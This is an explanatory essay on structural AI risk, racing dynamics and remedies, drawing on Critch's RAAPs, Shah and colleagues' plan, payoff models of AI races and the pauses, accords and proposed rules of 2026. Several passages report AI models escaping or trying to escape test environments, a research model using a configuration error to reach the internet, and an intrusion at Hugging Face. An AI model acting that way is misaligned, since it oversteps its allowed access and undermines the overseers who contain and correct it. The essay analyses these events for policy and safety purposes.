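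Researchers could separate the effects of set-up and training by running every developer's models in the same environments, some properly sealed and others with a path to a simulated internet. If nearly all the models used the path and hardly any tried to leave a sealed environment, the set-up would be the better explanation. If some models tried to escape sealed environments far more often than others, training would matter more. Researchers would learn little about haste from either result, because haste concerns the people who run the tests.

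METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of misbehaviour as well as the behaviour itself. The Decoder reports that METR's proposed questions include whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned changes would reliably address the causes. METR's own investigation at OpenAI did not cover either question, or whether the intrusion was part of a broader pattern.

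The recurrence of these incidents doesn't by itself show a RAAP. A faulty test environment that several companies use is like a flaw in many copies of one model, because nothing brings it back after a repair. Similar training wouldn't be enough either, unless something kept pushing developers back to it. Competition might do that, for example if a company lost customers after training its models to give up sooner. Competition could also keep testing unsafe, if a developer that paused its tests or added slower checks fell behind its rivals and then dropped the precautions. Such a reversal would be much stronger evidence of a RAAP than an incident at a fifth company.

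## What does the choice of category change about prevention and responsibility?

The choice of category affects which remedy people try first and who they expect to apply it. If the Hugging Face intrusion was mainly a case of misalignment, OpenAI can do most of the prevention itself by changing how it trains and monitors its models. If competition was behind it, the remedy may also have to cover OpenAI's rivals.

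### Two kinds of remedy

Critch's two remedies for the Production Web are giving the agents better preferences and reducing competitive pressure. The first would have to work at nearly every company, because even one firm that automates can start the process. The second requires someone with the power to set rules for all the companies.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch admits the work on competitive pressure is unfinished. Someone still has to work out how much pressure is tolerable in each industry, and what would convince people there that a new arrangement is more cooperative than the old one. The right amount of pressure is probably not zero, because firms that don't compete can overcharge their customers, as some of the AI sellers in Lee's experiment did.

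Combining remedies can reduce risk more than using one alone. Suppose a disaster happens only if a model has a serious flaw (a 20% chance) and its developer skips the test that would have found it (a 50% chance). If the two are independent, the risk is 10%. Better alignment that halves the chance of a flaw cuts the risk to 5%, and so does a rule that halves the chance of a skipped test. Doing both cuts it to 2.5%. These figures are the same whether the disaster is called an accident or a structural failure, so the choice between remedies should depend on what each one costs and who can apply it.

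The same example shows why *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns against asking what share of existential risk is structural. Removing either the flaw or the pressure to skip the test would prevent the whole disaster, so the full 10% could be attributed to each cause.

Researchers have surveyed people about existential risk scenarios since at least 2021, and the answers to any such survey are ambiguous if its options overlap. An expert who gives 10% to "an AI race" and 10% to "misaligned AI" may mean two separate disasters, for a total of 20%, or one disaster that fits both descriptions, for a total of 10%. If the answers must add up to 100%, the expert has to split the probability of that one disaster arbitrarily between the two options. A funder who divided money in proportion to the answers would partly be responding to the wording of the options.

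### Who works on structural risks?

Shah and colleagues group risks by remedy, which makes their scheme useful for planning a developer's work. Their plan for Google DeepMind covers misuse and misalignment and leaves out the other two areas, mistakes and structural risks. They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from them unlikely, and structural risks because a developer can do much less about them. They write that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, and that people may have to settle politically what would count as a solution.

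This is a reasonable division of labour, since an AI company can't pass laws and many people would object if it could. It was also an informed choice, because Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the structural perspective, co-wrote the paper. Shah and colleagues also think their technical work will help indirectly, because if developers can align a model with almost any training target, regulators can hold them to standards that are hard to write as precise rules.

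But the plan doesn't assign the risks it omits to anyone else. These risks include the gradual loss of human control and the possibility that everyone comes to rely on the same AI assistant for important moral decisions. Competition also affects the safety work the plan does cover, because a race with rivals determines how long a company's staff have to run the tests it decides a model needs. Shah and colleagues recognise this danger and call for wider agreement on standards to prevent a race to the bottom, but one company can't produce that agreement alone.

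Critch saw a similar gap among researchers in 2021. Some did technical work on extinction risk from AI and others did technical work on processes among many agents, but hardly anyone did both. He thought multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn while interacting, could help close the gap because its researchers already study how alliances form and how groups overuse shared resources. He singled out Dafoe's work with DeepMind researchers on cooperative AI as an important exception.

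### Would a rival slow down too?

Whether the real AI race is a RAAP depends largely on how rivals respond when a competitor holds back.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, examines this question for states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work. The paper begins with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then revises them.

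| Outcome | Payoff to country A, as supporters of racing see it | Payoff to country A after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, A does better by racing whether or not B races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because they think a race would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone because a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, so a lead may not bring lasting dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

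That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. If B's choice is fixed, A never loses by racing, even with the revised payoffs. If B holds back, A gets 3 whether or not it races. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice for A if it sees any chance that B will race. Their case depends on another of their claims, that B is much less likely to race if A holds back.

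Let r be the chance that B races if A races, and h the chance that B races if A holds back. With the revised payoffs, A can expect 3 − 2r from racing and 3 − 3h from holding back. Holding back is better when

h < 2r / 3

If B would race with 90% probability if A races, restraint is better for A only if it lowers that probability below 60%. With the original payoffs, the probability would have to fall below about 27%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to take only the order of the payoffs seriously, so these thresholds are only illustrative.

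The gap between r and h also shows whether the race is a RAAP. If the two are nearly equal, B races regardless of what A does, and the race passes the removal check. If h is much lower than r, one participant's restraint can largely prevent the race. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and talent still moved between countries. These reasons concern states, and companies may respond to one another differently.

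### The pauses of 2026

By August 2026, some observers thought the leading companies had already slowed down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, though he noted that the companies had no formal agreement. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to pace development of the most advanced AI. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

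Endorsements take little effort, so the pauses are better evidence. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and that training resumed on 1 October without internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

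A control loop would quickly return a system to its earlier course after a disturbance, and OpenAI's 11-day pause fits that pattern. But OpenAI says it resumed because it had completed the repairs. If so, competition didn't cause the return. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research said in October that they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for other weaknesses they had found in its internal systems earlier in the year. The pause was also too short to show whether customers, staff or investors would leave a company that held back for longer.

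Anthropic's delay is a better test. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he denied that an incident caused the delay and said Anthropic would use the time to strengthen safeguards. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were changing roles. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the lost time.

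One of OpenAI's rivals did slow down, but two months later and for its own reasons, so this is weak evidence that one company's restraint encourages restraint in others. It is equally hard to show that rivals gained from OpenAI's pause, since 11 days would barely affect a lead.

UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. The rise can't be credited to the delay, because a broker began covering the company with a favourable rating on the same day and Anthropic also joined a major share index. But it counts against the idea that investors immediately force a company that slows down to speed up again.

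Slowing down may even help AI companies financially. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that each new model costs more than the last, so investors can see a clearer path to profit if companies spend less on an endless race. If he's right, the restraint of late 2026 is weak evidence of what companies would do if restraint hurt them. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has more to lose from a slowdown, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs one.

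Clearer evidence may come in January 2027. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on security is unsatisfactory. The case for calling the race a RAAP will be much stronger if the company instead resumes with safeguards it considers inadequate because a rival has moved ahead. The case will be weaker if Anthropic extends the delay and keeps its customers and staff, especially if other companies wait too.

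### Rules for every company

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders argue that restraint by individual companies isn't enough. OpenAI's researchers want the whole industry to agree on common safety rules because careful companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones. But companies that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking competition law. Critch raised this problem in 2021, and OpenAI has since asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A slowdown required by law would avoid the problem.

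Amodei's second essay, published with the announcement of the delay, proposes five principles for such a law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and limits on the pace of the most advanced development. The speed limit includes a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to help build the next one.

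The wait would matter most if AI had already made development very fast. If companies made no progress during a 90-day wait, one that takes 60 days to build each generation of models would produce about 2.4 generations a year instead of 6.1, a fall of 60%. One that takes 300 days would slow down by only 23%. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because developers could keep working with older models. The rule would still weaken the incentive to race, since a company that finished first couldn't immediately use its new model to extend its lead.

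OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies could raise these limits in steps if they first proved that their safeguards worked. Altman and Brockman wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding, which is an argument that improving AI agents can't replace improving the rules. They suggested measuring progress by how accurately a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that companies calculate this measure differently. Without a comparable measure, a limit for every company would be hard to enforce. OpenAI also hasn't said what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

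The only joint arrangement already in place is the White House accord of 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

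| Measure | What it changes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | One company's training | Ended on 1 October |
| Anthropic's delay | One company's next model | In force until at least January |
| White House accord | Controls and oversight inside six companies | Voluntary, with the first deadline on 31 December |
| Amodei's five principles | What developers of the most powerful models may do, and how fast | Proposed |
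| OpenAI's stepwise limits | How capable models may become before companies prove their safeguards | Proposed, without a means of enforcement |

Six companies signed the accord, but it works mostly at the level of the individual agent. Each company promises to watch its own models more carefully, while the reward for moving faster than the others stays the same. Amodei's waiting period would reduce that reward, but it isn't law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

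David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape its rules to their own advantage. He argues that small companies, unlike large ones, can't absorb the fixed costs of compliance. Amodei says the rules should cover only companies at or near the leading edge, but he leaves the threshold to regulators, so it isn't yet clear whom the rules would burden. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried about capture. He argues that it usually happens slowly and out of public view, and that business loses influence as an issue attracts more public attention.

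### Can ordinary regulation handle a race?

Races to the bottom on safety are common, and governments have often ended them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives examples from meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation. Companies in these industries could save money on safety while others bore the cost of accidents. The races ended once inspections, standards or liability made the companies bear that cost. On this view, an AI race is a familiar market failure, and regulators should deal with it separately in each industry that uses AI.

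Narayanan and Kapoor's main AI example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, became the leader in safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose engineers had switched off Volvo's emergency brake, had to sell its self-driving unit. They argue that safety helped companies succeed commercially, though they compare only four companies (the fourth is Tesla), which also differed in other ways. If they are right, the pressures that may have encouraged Uber to cut corners were not the only incentives, because regulators and customers later punished carelessness.

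Liability works poorly for gradual harm like that in the Production Web scenario, and social media is an example. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. When a car crashes, investigators can usually trace the harm to a product, but it is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm damaged someone's health or a country's politics.

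The essay covers the use of AI in particular industries, excluding the military, and focuses less on races to develop new models. The incidents of 2026 happened during development, when companies were testing models on their own systems or a contractor's. A regulator for cars or medicines would have had no reason to inspect those tests. Many of the historical remedies could still work if legislators applied them directly to AI developers, for example by making a developer pay for any damage its models cause during testing.

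### Responsibility when no one agent is decisive

The structural perspective can make it seem that nobody is responsible. Critch mentions Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which asks who keeps a system going if everyone hates it. Alexander answers "Moloch", the name of an ancient god, rather than a person or group. This answer conveys how trapped the participants may feel, but it doesn't help determine which of them behaved badly.

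The replacement test can't answer that question either, because it concerns only whether the harm would have happened anyway, and a company can be reckless even when a rival would have done the same.

An agent can make a considerable difference even when it can't determine the outcome alone. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%, and if one company stops, that chance falls to about 19%. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, one company stopping would reduce expected deaths by about four million.

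But if the company's customers move to its rivals and the extra business raises each rival's chance to 6%, the total risk is about 22%, and the company's restraint has achieved very little. "Someone else would have done it" is therefore a claim about how rivals would respond, and a company that offers it as an excuse should be able to support it with evidence.

Even a well-supported excuse covers only the decisions that competition forces on a company. Competition might explain why OpenAI kept training new models in the summer of 2026, but not why the staff who investigated the June security alert advised that the test could continue, unless they were under pressure to finish it.

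Some agents can also change the rules that everyone else has to follow. AI companies do this by lobbying. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, and one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Governments have even more power to change the rules. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the US vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. If competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down, much of the responsibility for the race lies with the officials and legislators who could slow all of them at once.
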